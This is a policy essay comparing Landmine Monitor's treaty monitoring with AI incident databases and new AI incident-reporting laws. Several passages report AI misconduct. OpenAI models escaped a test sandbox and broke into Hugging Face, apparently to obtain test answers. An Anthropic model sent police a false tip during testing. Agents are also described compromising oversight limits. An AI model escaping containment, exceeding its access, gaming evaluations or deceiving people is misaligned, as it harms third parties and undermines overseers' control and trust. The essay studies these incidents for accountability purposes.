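# What makes independent civil-society monitoring of AI harms credible and influential

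## Treaty monitors and AI incident databases

In civil-society monitoring, people outside government and the industry concerned systematically record what states, armed groups or companies do. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) monitor elections, working conditions and the conduct of wars in this way. Landmine Monitor's researchers, for example, have reported every year since 1999 on how governments comply with the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, and diplomats now use the reports as a standard reference. Several groups now keep public records of harm from artificial intelligence, but none of those records has comparable standing. Comparing them with Landmine Monitor helps show what a private group needs before outsiders believe its findings and act on them.

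### The Mine Ban Treaty and its monitor

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it or comes near, and it can stay live for decades. Jerry White, an American who later co-founded a network of mine survivors, lost his right foot in 1984 to a mine that Syrian soldiers had laid in the Golan Heights in 1967. He wrote in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that mines were killing or maiming more than 26,000 people each year.

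The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. A state party, which is legally bound by the treaty, also may not help others do any of this. It must destroy its stocks within four years, except for some mines it may keep for training. It has ten years to clear the mines on its territory but can apply for more time. It must also file a yearly transparency report on its compliance. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

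The pressure for the ban had come largely from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition that began in 1992 and grew to more than 1,400 organisations in over ninety countries. It shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with Jody Williams, then its best-known figure. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *History*, governments already relied on the campaign's information about mines while they were negotiating the treaty. The treaty's regular source of information on compliance was going to be states' reports on themselves. The ICBL wanted a second source, and in June 1998, after months of discussion, it agreed to create Landmine Monitor.

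That September, 150 campaigners met in Dublin to look for a model to copy. They reviewed how people monitor treaties on nuclear disarmament, the environment, refugees and children's rights, as well as human rights in Angola. No single scheme fitted, but they came away with a set of common tools. These were a network of researchers, a central database and an annual report, and the Monitor still had all three when it started work.

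The first report ran to 1,100 pages and covered every country, including the fifty or so that had not signed the treaty. The ICBL released it on 3 May 1999 in Maputo, Mozambique, at the first meeting of the states parties, so that the governments under review had it when they discussed the treaty. Much of the news was good. The researchers counted sixteen countries still producing antipersonnel mines, down from fifty-four. They also reported that the governments of Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had used mines in 1998 after signing the treaty.

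The Monitor's researchers collected and analysed publicly available information, and governments could decline to answer their questions. Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, one of the five organisations that ran the project, wrote in the UNIDIR journal that the Monitor is not "a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". In the same issue, Trevor Findlay described verification as a means of detecting violations, deterring would-be violators and giving honest parties a way to prove that they comply. Inspectors under a formal regime typically have a right to enter a site, which the Monitor's researchers did not have.

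The ICBL's project has since expanded to cover the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it became Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor in December 2009. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, many of which fail to explode and then act much like mines. On its website, the Monitor describes itself as the "de-facto monitoring regime" for both treaties. "De facto" is accurate because the Monitor began as an initiative of the campaign, not as an organ of the treaty.

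### Four records of harm from AI

AI incident databases loosely define an incident as an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm. The exact definition varies by database, and there was no consensus definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the closest of the four to the Monitor in its working method, because people edit it. Its founder, the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor, modelled it on aviation, where he argues that travel became safe because the industry studied and archived its accidents. Work on the database began in late 2018, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). It launched publicly in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. A separate non-profit,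 the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it, with three voting board members and McGregor as executive director. Anyone may submit an incident, and editors decide what goes in. The work depends on few people. The leaderboard in AI Incident Database's *About* credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database home page was Incident 1828. Incident numbers are identifiers, so they indicate the size of the collection only roughly, but they are rising quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 additions for May to July, ending at number 1618, and the numbering advanced by another 210 over the next three and a half months.

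AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) has a broader scope, covering disputes over a system as well as harmful events. The AI Incident Database credits the collection to Charlie Pownall in its list of related projects. It began in June 2019 as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of tools, and later became a public resource. AIAAIC describes itself as independent, open and in the public interest. In August 2021, the public-relations magazine Influence (2021) reported that the collection held more than 700 events, going back to 2012. An undated notice, beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives a figure above 1,000.

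The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM) belongs to an intergovernmental body, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but it does a similar job to civil-society monitors without a human editor. An OECD expert group develops it with support from a private foundation. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service gathers over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that concern AI into incidents, hazards and irrelevant matter. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This procedure replaced older machine-learning methods in November 2024. By late November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,300 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AIID's total. The gap is probably due more to the inclusion of hazards and the absence of a human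 editor than to better detection of incidents.

The fourth, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It takes all its incidents from the AIID, so its coverage grows with that database. The company Arcola AI runs a language-model pipeline that rates the severity of harm from the reports on each incident. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists thirteen kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to what people know and believe, each rated on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT group warns users to treat the patterns as indicative, partly because reporting to the AIID is voluntary.

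### Being believed and being heeded

A monitor's credibility is the degree to which people who do not share its aims have reason to believe its findings. Its influence is the change in what somebody does because of those findings, whether a regulator or the monitored party, meaning the state, armed group or company whose conduct it records. *Credibility and compromises* (2012), a concluding chapter in *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs*, edited by Gourevitch, Lake and Stein, treats credibility as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for an NGO that wants social change. A believable NGO may still face a task too large for it, or an audience that does not care. "Necessary" may be a little strong, since a company can react to a damaging story that nobody has checked, but it seems right as a description of what a monitor can rely on year after year.

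The AIID has shaped how experts and standards bodies talk about incidents, but the organisations best placed to supply the facts have mostly kept them to themselves. McGregor calls the database the world's "standard measure" of real-world AI harms, and reports that the OECD built its common framework for incident reporting on foundations that the AIID helped to lay. He is praising his own project, but the MIT group's decision to build on the AIID's records is independent evidence that other researchers take them seriously. A central aim of the project was for companies and governments to collect incidents themselves and share them. After eight years, McGregor writes, this has not happened in the way he hoped. Companies fear that a written record of harm will be used against them in court. Some engineers may still have changed products after reading the database's entries.

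*Beyond virtue* (2012), the opening chapter of the same volume, argues that a sceptic needs more than an NGO's good character to believe its reports. The volume's account offers four sources of credibility: shared interests, costly effort, penalties for falsehood and outside checks. People ordinarily believe NGOs because they seem virtuous. NGOs attract dedicated people who work hard for little money, and surveys have found that the public trusts them more than it trusts governments or businesses. But the public is usually far from the factory or the polling station and has to rely on the NGO's own report of what happened there. Many NGOs have also grown into large organisations with budgets and reputations to protect.

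Shared interests make a source credible because a source that wants the same thing as its listener gains little by misleading them. Sources whose interests may differ from their listeners' are harder to trust. Kaleen, a label for hand-woven rugs that manufacturers sponsored or controlled, had trouble winning over shoppers. Relying on shared interests has a drawback for a monitor, which will be most credible to people already on its side. The ICBL openly campaigned for a ban. Fortunately for it, every state party had formally committed itself to the same goal, so Mozambique's government, for example, could hardly object that it did not share the Monitor's purpose. The United States, Russia and China could make that objection because they were all outside the treaty in 1999.

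Substantial effort lends credibility because somebody indifferent to the truth would not make it. Outsiders could not easily observe the effect of Rugmark, another rug label, so it built schools as tangible proof of its commitment. However, the schools gave shoppers no evidence about who wove a particular rug. The Monitor instead put its effort into the findings themselves, sending more than eighty people to gather information in over 100 countries. The AIID's editors can claim something similar on a smaller scale. OECD AIM's automated pipeline can process far more news with far less work per entry, so the existence of an entry there is weaker evidence of anyone's commitment to getting it right.

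A source that can be penalised for falsehoods has something to lose. For an NGO, that is mostly its reputation, and with it its donors. After September 2001, Western governments worried that the charity Islamic Relief might be passing money to terrorists, and it reformed its institutions to show that it worked as other aid organisations did. Kiva, which arranges small loans between individuals, had to answer friendly critics who thought its website oversimplified how the lending worked. The Monitor risked this kind of penalty from the start by naming governments that could dispute its claims. After the first report came out, Senegal and Turkey both denied using mines in the period it covered. Their denials don't settle who was right, but a monitor that expects to be contradicted has good reason to be careful.

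AI incident databases risk less of their credibility on each entry than treaty monitors do. The AIID's editors put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in most of their titles, which is fair to the accused but means they vouch for the existence of a news report more than for its truth. The OECD goes further and says it does not independently verify the information in its monitor. This caution protects the publisher, but it also removes one reason a doubtful reader might have had to believe the entry.

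The fourth source is outside checks. The third depends on them, because an organisation faces no consequences for an error that nobody can find. The organisations in *Credibility and compromises* opened their finances to scrutiny, set up governing bodies free of conflicts of interest and joined professional communities whose members would notice bad work. Readers can compare the Monitor with what a state has declared in its own transparency report. They can also trace an AIID entry to the news stories behind it and download the whole database, which is a real strength. However, they usually can't trace an incident beyond the news coverage. McGregor points out that the companies have the engineering teams and operational context to understand why a system failed.

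### Who is watched, and under what rule

Weapons monitors mostly watch states, and they do so under a treaty, though the Monitor also covers governments that never signed and rebel groups that could not. AI databases mostly track companies, but more than a third of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 concerned scams and impersonation (27) or political influence operations (25). The culprit in such cases is often an unidentified fraudster or an anonymous account, and many of the incident titles name no AI developer. Atherton cautions that the groupings partly reflect what the editors chose to research, such as a long search through the Kosovo press, so they don't show how common each harm is. They still show that an AI database often has no single party to hold to account, whereas the Monitor nearly always has a government or an armed group.

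The larger difference is that a treaty monitor can appeal to a written rule. When the Monitor reported that Angola was laying mines, Angola had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and its government might have argued that it was not yet bound. Goose and Wareham had an answer in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars a state that has signed a treaty from acting to defeat its purpose. The argument was about how to interpret a text that both sides had.

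Some AI incidents break a definite rule. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with invented citations, and American prosecutors have brought cases over sexual deepfakes under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. New laws in the European Union and California also require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones. Many other incidents can't be judged against a definite rule. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. An editor can record that as an incident because something went wrong, but would need to identify a specific commitment by Waymo before saying that the company had broken one, as Goose and Wareham could say of Angola.

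## Rules and official reports as a yardstick

A written rule is most useful to a monitor when official reports also describe how well each party is following it. The Monitor's researchers can compare a government's yearly transparency report with the treaty and with what they learn elsewhere. The new laws on AI incidents give outsiders much less to compare, mainly because companies report in confidence and only when something has gone wrong.

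### Duties with dates

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of antipersonnel mines gives each state four years to destroy its stockpiles (Article 4) and ten to clear mined land (Article 5), counted from the day the treaty enters into force for that state. Anyone with a list of ratifications can therefore work out each country's deadlines. Mary Wareham, who helped to set up the Monitor, reports in a chapter of *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (Borrie and Martin Randin, 2006) that by the end of 2004, every state party whose four-year deadline had passed had met it, except Djibouti, which was two days late, and Turkmenistan. A monitor could not be so exact if governments had promised only to destroy their mines as soon as possible.

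The ten-year deadline is looser because a state party can ask for up to ten more years, and can ask again when those run out. It must explain in its request why it needs the time, what money and equipment it has, and what the delay will mean for people and the environment. The other states parties then vote, and a simple majority of those present decides. Extensions weaken the deadline, but each request gives the Monitor another official document to check. A meeting report from the United Nations (2007) includes a template for these requests, which makes them easier to compare. The first ten-year deadlines fell in 2009, and by 2005 the Monitor was already naming states that seemed unlikely to meet theirs.

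Governments moved more slowly where the treaty set no date. Article 9 requires them to enforce the ban at home, and by 2005 only 44 of the 147 states parties had passed legislation to do so. Parliaments are often slow, so the missing deadline is probably only part of the reason.

### What governments must declare

Article 7 requires each state party to file a transparency report. A new state party has 180 days to file its first report and must then update it by 30 April each year. The government reports the number and type of mines in its stockpile, with lot numbers if possible, and the location of known and suspected minefields, with as much detail as it can on what is buried there and since when. It lists the mines it has destroyed and those it is keeping for training, along with the institutions that may hold them. It also describes how and where it destroys mines, what is happening to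 its mine factories, how it warns people about mined areas and what it has done to enforce the ban. For each type of mine it owns or is known to have produced, it supplies technical details and colour photographs to help clearance teams recognise it.

A sceptic can check whether the figures in these reports add up. If a government declares 100,000 mines and later reports destroying 80,000 and keeping 5,000, anyone can ask what happened to the other 15,000. Wareham writes that the Monitor found discrepancies in the numbers of mines governments reported destroying, and tried to get an explanation before publishing. At first, only the Monitor and the ICBL asked such questions.

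Governments send their treaty reports to the UN Secretary-General, who must pass them on to the other states parties. The treaty does not require governments to publish the reports, but in practice they became public, and UN officials also summarised them. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2001) papers for a committee meeting in May 2001 include UN tables on the status of reports and on the mines that states were keeping.

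### From a question to an inspection

Under Article 8, a state party that doubts another's compliance can send it a request for clarification through the Secretary-General. The other state has 28 days to answer. If it doesn't, or if its answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can take the matter to the next regular meeting of states parties or propose a special one. If at least a third of the states parties support a special meeting within 14 days, the Secretary-General must convene it within another 14 days.

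The states at either meeting can vote, by a simple majority, to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. Nationals of the country that asked for the mission cannot take part. The experts must give at least 72 hours' notice and can stay for up to 14 days. The host must let them into any place under its control where they could expect to find relevant facts, although it may protect sensitive equipment and constitutional rights. After the mission reports, the states parties can ask the host to correct the problem. If they can't reach consensus on this request, they can make it by a two-thirds majority. The ICBL cannot start this process because only a state party can.

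Trevor Findlay, who ran the verification research group VERTIC in London, called these arrangements rudimentary in the UNIDIR journal in 1999. The treaty, he wrote, "relies totally on self-reporting" for its baseline data. It has no permanent inspectors and no standing body to judge what governments declare. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention make routine visits, so a visit is not in itself an accusation. A mission under Article 8 normally follows an allegation, and Findlay expected governments to see any request for one as inflammatory, however reasonable the grounds. Calling a special meeting can take four weeks, long enough to hide evidence, whereas the equivalent decision under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes no more than twelve hours.

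These weaknesses resulted from a compromise. Austria's first draft of the treaty, in February 1997, had no verification provisions. Germany wanted the usual arms-control checks, Mexico wanted none, and Canada argued for something in between. Many campaigners were willing to give up strict checks to get a treaty quickly. Findlay thought it would be "churlish" to condemn the result, because holding out for inspections would have led to more deaths and lost limbs.

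He also argued that NGOs can monitor mines much more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons, and can publicise an alleged violation when an official body would find it difficult to do so. Some parts of the ban would still be hard for anyone to check, because small factories and hidden stockpiles are difficult to find. People eventually discover mines in the ground, though often only when one injures somebody.

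### Testing what governments declare

Outsiders can check even a hidden stockpile, as happened in Nigeria. In February 2001 the Nigerian army said that it had used up most of its antipersonnel mines in the civil war and destroyed the rest soon afterwards. In January 2002 an ammunition depot in Lagos caught fire, and that May the states parties saw a presentation about the disaster. The Monitor noticed antipersonnel mines in photographs of items from the wreckage and asked Nigeria to explain. In its first transparency report, in 2004, Nigeria declared 3,364 mines, all of which it intended to keep for training and development. Wareham credits the Monitor with bringing about the admission. The sequence of events is consistent with this, although Nigeria had to file a report anyway. The photographs were much more revealing because the army had already said its mines were gone, so they showed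 that an official account was wrong as well as that Nigeria had mines.

Some governments copied wording from the Monitor's country updates into their transparency reports, and the Monitor's researchers sometimes commented on drafts. This probably made the reports fuller, but it also means that a government report that agrees with the Monitor is not always independent confirmation.

The share of states parties that had filed their initial report rose from 63% in 2001 to 96% by October 2005. The Monitor issued lists of governments with overdue reports, and its researchers went from ministry to ministry asking for them. According to Wareham, this pressure sometimes helped officials get stockpile figures from their own reluctant defence ministries. A group of states led by Belgium also promoted reporting from 2000, and VERTIC, in cooperation with the ICBL, produced a guide to filling in the forms.

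Part of the rise would probably have happened anyway. A state files its initial report only once, so even a government that was three years late counts towards the 96%. Fewer governments were also facing the deadline for the first time, because eighty-six states had ratified by September 1999 and only about sixty more joined over the next six years. Still, the number of late governments fell from 37 in 2001 to 6 in 2005, so many of them did catch up. No one can say how many would have done so without the Monitor, because it covered every country from the start and left no unmonitored group for comparison. The percentages cover only initial reports, not the yearly updates.

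### Terms that governments read differently

A written rule is less useful as a yardstick when the parties disagree about what it means. Article 1 forbids a state party to "assist" anyone in doing what the treaty bans, but governments disagreed about how this applied to soldiers fighting alongside an ally that still used mines. Zimbabwe's troops had served with Congolese forces that used mines, and its law offered possible protection to people in such operations if they took no active part in banned activities. Australia, which was fighting alongside the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq, read the treaty as allowing "indirect support", such as guarding foreign troops while they did something the treaty bans. The ICBL asked the states parties to agree on one reading. They did not, but the Monitor collected their positions and identified 36 states parties that had ruled out helping to plan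 or carry out the use of mines in joint operations.

Governments also disagreed about anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when somebody tampers with it. Under Article 2, having such a device does not make an anti-vehicle mine an antipersonnel mine. The Australian Government (1998) wrote the same exception into national law. The ICBL argued that the exception could not cover a device so sensitive that an innocent act would set off the mine. The treaty's wording gives this argument some support, since it defines the device as one that reacts when somebody tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. The ICBL feared that some states were keeping mines that others considered illegal and were destroying. At the final negotiations in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States had already sought a definition that would allow some of its anti-tank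 weapons with antipersonnel features, and the other governments refused.

Article 3 lets a state party keep some mines for training and research, up to "the minimum number absolutely necessary", but gives no figure. In the UNIDIR journal, Findlay compared this to the unspecified amount of whaling that Japan could carry out for science. Most governments had agreed in discussions that they meant hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. By 2005, 74 states parties were keeping more than 248,000 mines, and Brazil, Turkey, Algeria, Bangladesh and Sweden held nearly a third of the total.

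The ICBL had more success with these training mines than with the other two disputes. Wareham lists 22 governments that had cut the number they were keeping, including Ecuador, which had at first declared more than 170,000. This is probably because Article 7 requires every government to declare how many mines it keeps. It does not require them to report on joint operations or sensitive fuses, and most governments were reluctant to volunteer information about the fuses. The limit on training mines was also vague, but the Monitor could do more with it because governments had to declare a figure.

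### AI reporting rules in late 2026

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report incidents, but they have not required companies to publish those reports. The table compares three AI laws and one American bill with Article 7.

| Rule | What to report | To whom | By when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, Article 7 | Stockpiles, minefields, destruction, mines kept for training | UN Secretary-General | 180 days after joining, then every 30 April | In practice, the full report |
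| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No routine publication of reports |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours | Developers' safety protocols; yearly report from a new state office |
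| H.R. 9333 (proposed) | AI flaws, voluntarily | A programme under the US standards agency, NIST | No deadline | Undecided |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights, or seriously damages property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will have a separate duty to report such incidents to national authorities.

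California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). "Frontier" refers to the most capable models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist or NGO cannot use that law to obtain them. It also exempts whistleblower reports and companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

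New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the Act's 72-hour reporting deadline with the tiered deadlines found elsewhere. The bill the legislature passed was broad enough to count incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law, so the final scope may be narrower.

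In June, three members of the U.S. Congress introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026). The revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody or something to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm follows. This definition covers much more than the three laws do. NIST would set up a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, and a university or research institution could run it.

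The bill would do less about incidents. NIST would bring together companies, academics and civil-society groups to consider whether a voluntary system for tracking them would be worth the cost. The same kinds of groups would help develop norms on when to make flaws public. A monitor could therefore influence disclosure norms, but it would have no guarantee of access to incident data. A competing proposal, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Neither bill is likely to pass quickly. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,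 2026).

Companies can also share incident information voluntarily. In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published guidance on what they call control incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes these as cases in which an AI agent, acting without instructions, compromises the limits or human oversight its operator has put in place. The guidance also covers near-misses and offers companies a way to share information about both with the agencies. Several large developers have an agreement to share threats and vulnerabilities with one another, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear.

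### An incident below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an isolated environment without open internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

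OpenAI did not have to report the breach to California. Jonathan Snow, a senior official in the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that the law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation. The public learned the details from the two companies and from outside investigators, including the research group METR, to whom OpenAI had granted limited access.

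Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower law, telling Mission Local that the state had never intended it to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This is reasonable for an emergency agency, which does not want reports of minor incidents. But the law's threshold is a poor guide to which incidents matter, because it excludes the Hugging Face breach, one of the first publicly disclosed cases of AI models attacking another company by themselves.

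OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU. However, the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers, as Zaheed Kara notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief for GovAI. Kara recommends that governments require reports on near-misses and on incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular AI agent, and rules on which data companies must preserve. Companies would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they did. Governments would also test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

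None of GovAI's seven recommendations is to publish the reports. The brief is mainly about what regulators and developers can learn from failures. Governments could adopt all seven recommendations and still leave outside monitors relying on what companies choose to disclose.

### Working without the reports

An outside monitor still has something to measure against when official reports are confidential. Governments outside the treaty have no duty to file transparency reports, but Landmine Monitor published the names and locations of Russian mine manufacturers in 1999. It later found evidence that Nepal was making mines, and Nepal's government then acknowledged it.

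Confidential reports can also become public. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an older agreement, restricts mines without banning them. Governments that had accepted it used to keep their yearly reports under it confidential. The Monitor's researchers obtained and published information from the reports anyway, and the governments eventually opened them to the public. Wareham thinks the example of Article 7 also helped. AI researchers would find this harder to repeat because a report under SB 53 goes to a single state office, whereas the mine reports circulated among many governments.

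SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish an account of how they manage severe risks. CSIS notes that companies often redact these documents, but a monitor could still compare a company's conduct with its own stated rules. Incidents also become public in other ways. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies that their agents had breached.

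More seriously, outsiders cannot tell when an incident report is missing. Every state party owes a transparency report on a known date, so the Monitor can print a list of the governments that have not filed. A company owes an incident report only if an incident has taken place, and in California the deadline depends on when the company discovers it. Outsiders may not know that an incident happened or when the company discovered it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer writes that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If a 15-day rule like California's had applied, that notice could have been on time even though it came more than two months after the event.

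If California's office receives no reports in a given year, outsiders won't know whether nothing happened, nothing met the threshold, or a company failed to report an incident. Legislators have the same difficulty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

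There are good arguments for keeping the contents of reports confidential, including companies' fear of lawsuits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists many uses for incident information that do not require making it public, such as improving products and evaluating safeguards. But a regulator could keep the details private and still publish who filed a report, when, and what kind of incident it concerned. California's yearly summary will disclose less because it will be anonymised and aggregated. A monitor may learn from it how many incidents companies reported, but will struggle to tell whether they include the ones it already knows about.

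## How monitors gather evidence

Because official reports are often missing or incomplete, monitors have to find much of their evidence themselves. Landmine Monitor recruited residents of the countries it covered, who could ask questions there. The AI databases rely mostly on published news stories, so their editors rarely learn of a harm that no reporter has noticed.

### The Monitor's year

For its 2004 report, the Monitor had 110 researchers from 93 countries, its largest network up to that point. Most came from organisations in the ICBL, several were journalists, and few were professionals in mine clearance. The network held a global meeting each year. The report covered the same topics for every country, including who was using, making, trading or storing mines, how clearance was going and who was paying for it, how many people mines had killed or injured, and what help survivors received.

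According to Wareham's chapter for Borrie and Martin Randin, the researchers' interviewees included diplomats, UN officials, NGO staff, journalists, refugees, mine survivors and their families, and people living near minefields. Soldiers and rebels also talked on condition of anonymity. The researchers also read news reports, parliamentary hearings and other people's investigations. They kept simple databases of casualties, which helped them look for new mine use. For example, an injury on a path that villagers had long used safely could mean somebody had recently laid a mine there.

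Researchers could sometimes watch what a government did instead of only asking about it. Governments routinely invited campaigners, survivors and journalists to see them destroy their stockpiles of mines, and turned away only a handful of people. A researcher who attended could confirm that the government had destroyed some mines, but not that it had declared all of them.

If researchers found evidence of a serious violation, the Monitor wrote to the government for a response before publishing. The editors had less than three months to turn the research into a report of several hundred pages on every country in the world. The 110 researchers had widely varying educational backgrounds, and only 22 spoke English as a first language. The editors had to summarise the research and bring it to a common standard, and they probably did not have time to remove every inconsistency. A short entry on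 one country might have meant that little had happened there, or that its researcher had found less.

Local researchers were worth this trouble because they usually understood their country better than a visitor would. Most stayed for several reports and built lasting contacts. A researcher who asks the same ministry the same question every year is also more likely to notice when the answer changes. In countries outside the treaty, including Laos, Myanmar and Sri Lanka, the Monitor recorded villagers clearing mines themselves. Wareham writes that the Monitor was often the only source to document such local efforts.

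The network was weakest in the countries that were hardest to study. Forty countries were outside the treaty in 2005, and in more than three-quarters of them civil society and the media found it extremely difficult to work freely. The ICBL had researchers or campaign contacts in 22 of the forty. Wareham also admits that combining research with campaigning had exhausted many members, most of them poorly paid or unpaid, and that their research had become less probing as a result.

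Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *What we do* mentions occasional investigative missions but rules out "hot war-zone reporting". During a war, the Monitor's researchers therefore depend on journalists, aid workers, refugees and others who have been there. Wareham thought that they would still hear about most new mine-laying, because information technology and the growing number of NGOs and reporters in conflict zones had made it difficult to hide. The Monitor had sent no mission to Darfur, in Sudan, because none of the many sources there had reported any mine use. That was reasonable because Darfur had attracted a lot of outside attention. In a war that few outsiders can reach, a lack of reports would be much weaker evidence that nobody was laying mines.

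The Monitor now has far fewer local researchers. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) credits a network of more than a dozen researchers, who covered more than thirty countries with help from campaigners. A team of twelve, divided into groups on ban policy, the impact of mines, and funding, does much of the work. From January to October 2025, the team did research, updated the country profiles and drafted chapters on each theme. An editorial consultant did the final editing in October and November with support from the project manager and two interns, and the report came out in December. It mainly covers 2024, with some information from as late as October 2025.

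The smaller team has probably made the report more consistent, since the same few people cover a topic such as casualties in every country. They also have much more time than the editors had in 2004. But the Monitor has given up some local knowledge. A specialist abroad can read a government's transparency report as well as a local researcher can, but is less likely to know which army officer is willing to talk to a researcher.

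### From a news story to an AIID entry

According to its own account, the AI Incident Database began with contributors typing keywords into Google and opening the promising links on the first three pages of results. It now encourages the public to submit events even if they are unsure whether the events qualify.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how an editor handles a submission. The editor first saves the source as a "report", with its author, date, web address and full text, and may not reword it. The editor then looks for an existing entry on the same event and, if there is one, adds the report to it. Otherwise, the editor creates a new incident with a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The entry also gives a date and identifies who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. The original text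 stays separate from the summary, so readers can compare the two.

To qualify as an incident, a submission must describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system and some actual or narrowly avoided harm. The AI must have helped cause the harm, and at least one source must support the essential facts. The editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company's AI project leaks staff data because ordinary access controls were badly set, the leak does not qualify, because it would probably have happened anyway.

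The AIID's editors prefer a public document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, as the main source for an entry, followed by independent journalism with clear sourcing, then specialised or local reports that contain facts unavailable elsewhere. They use a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. The guide does not instruct editors to interview victims, visit sites or telephone the company, so they do the same reading as a Monitor researcher without conducting interviews.

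One editor interviewed by the AI Incident Database said that finding out when a harm began and who had developed the system could take a lot of research. Because the database has so few editors, its contents depend heavily on what each of them decides to look for. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, for example, began with reports of AI-generated videos around an election, and he then worked backwards in time. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Most of those fifteen had received little or no attention from foreign media. Similar searches in other small countries might find just as many.

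### Sorting the news by software

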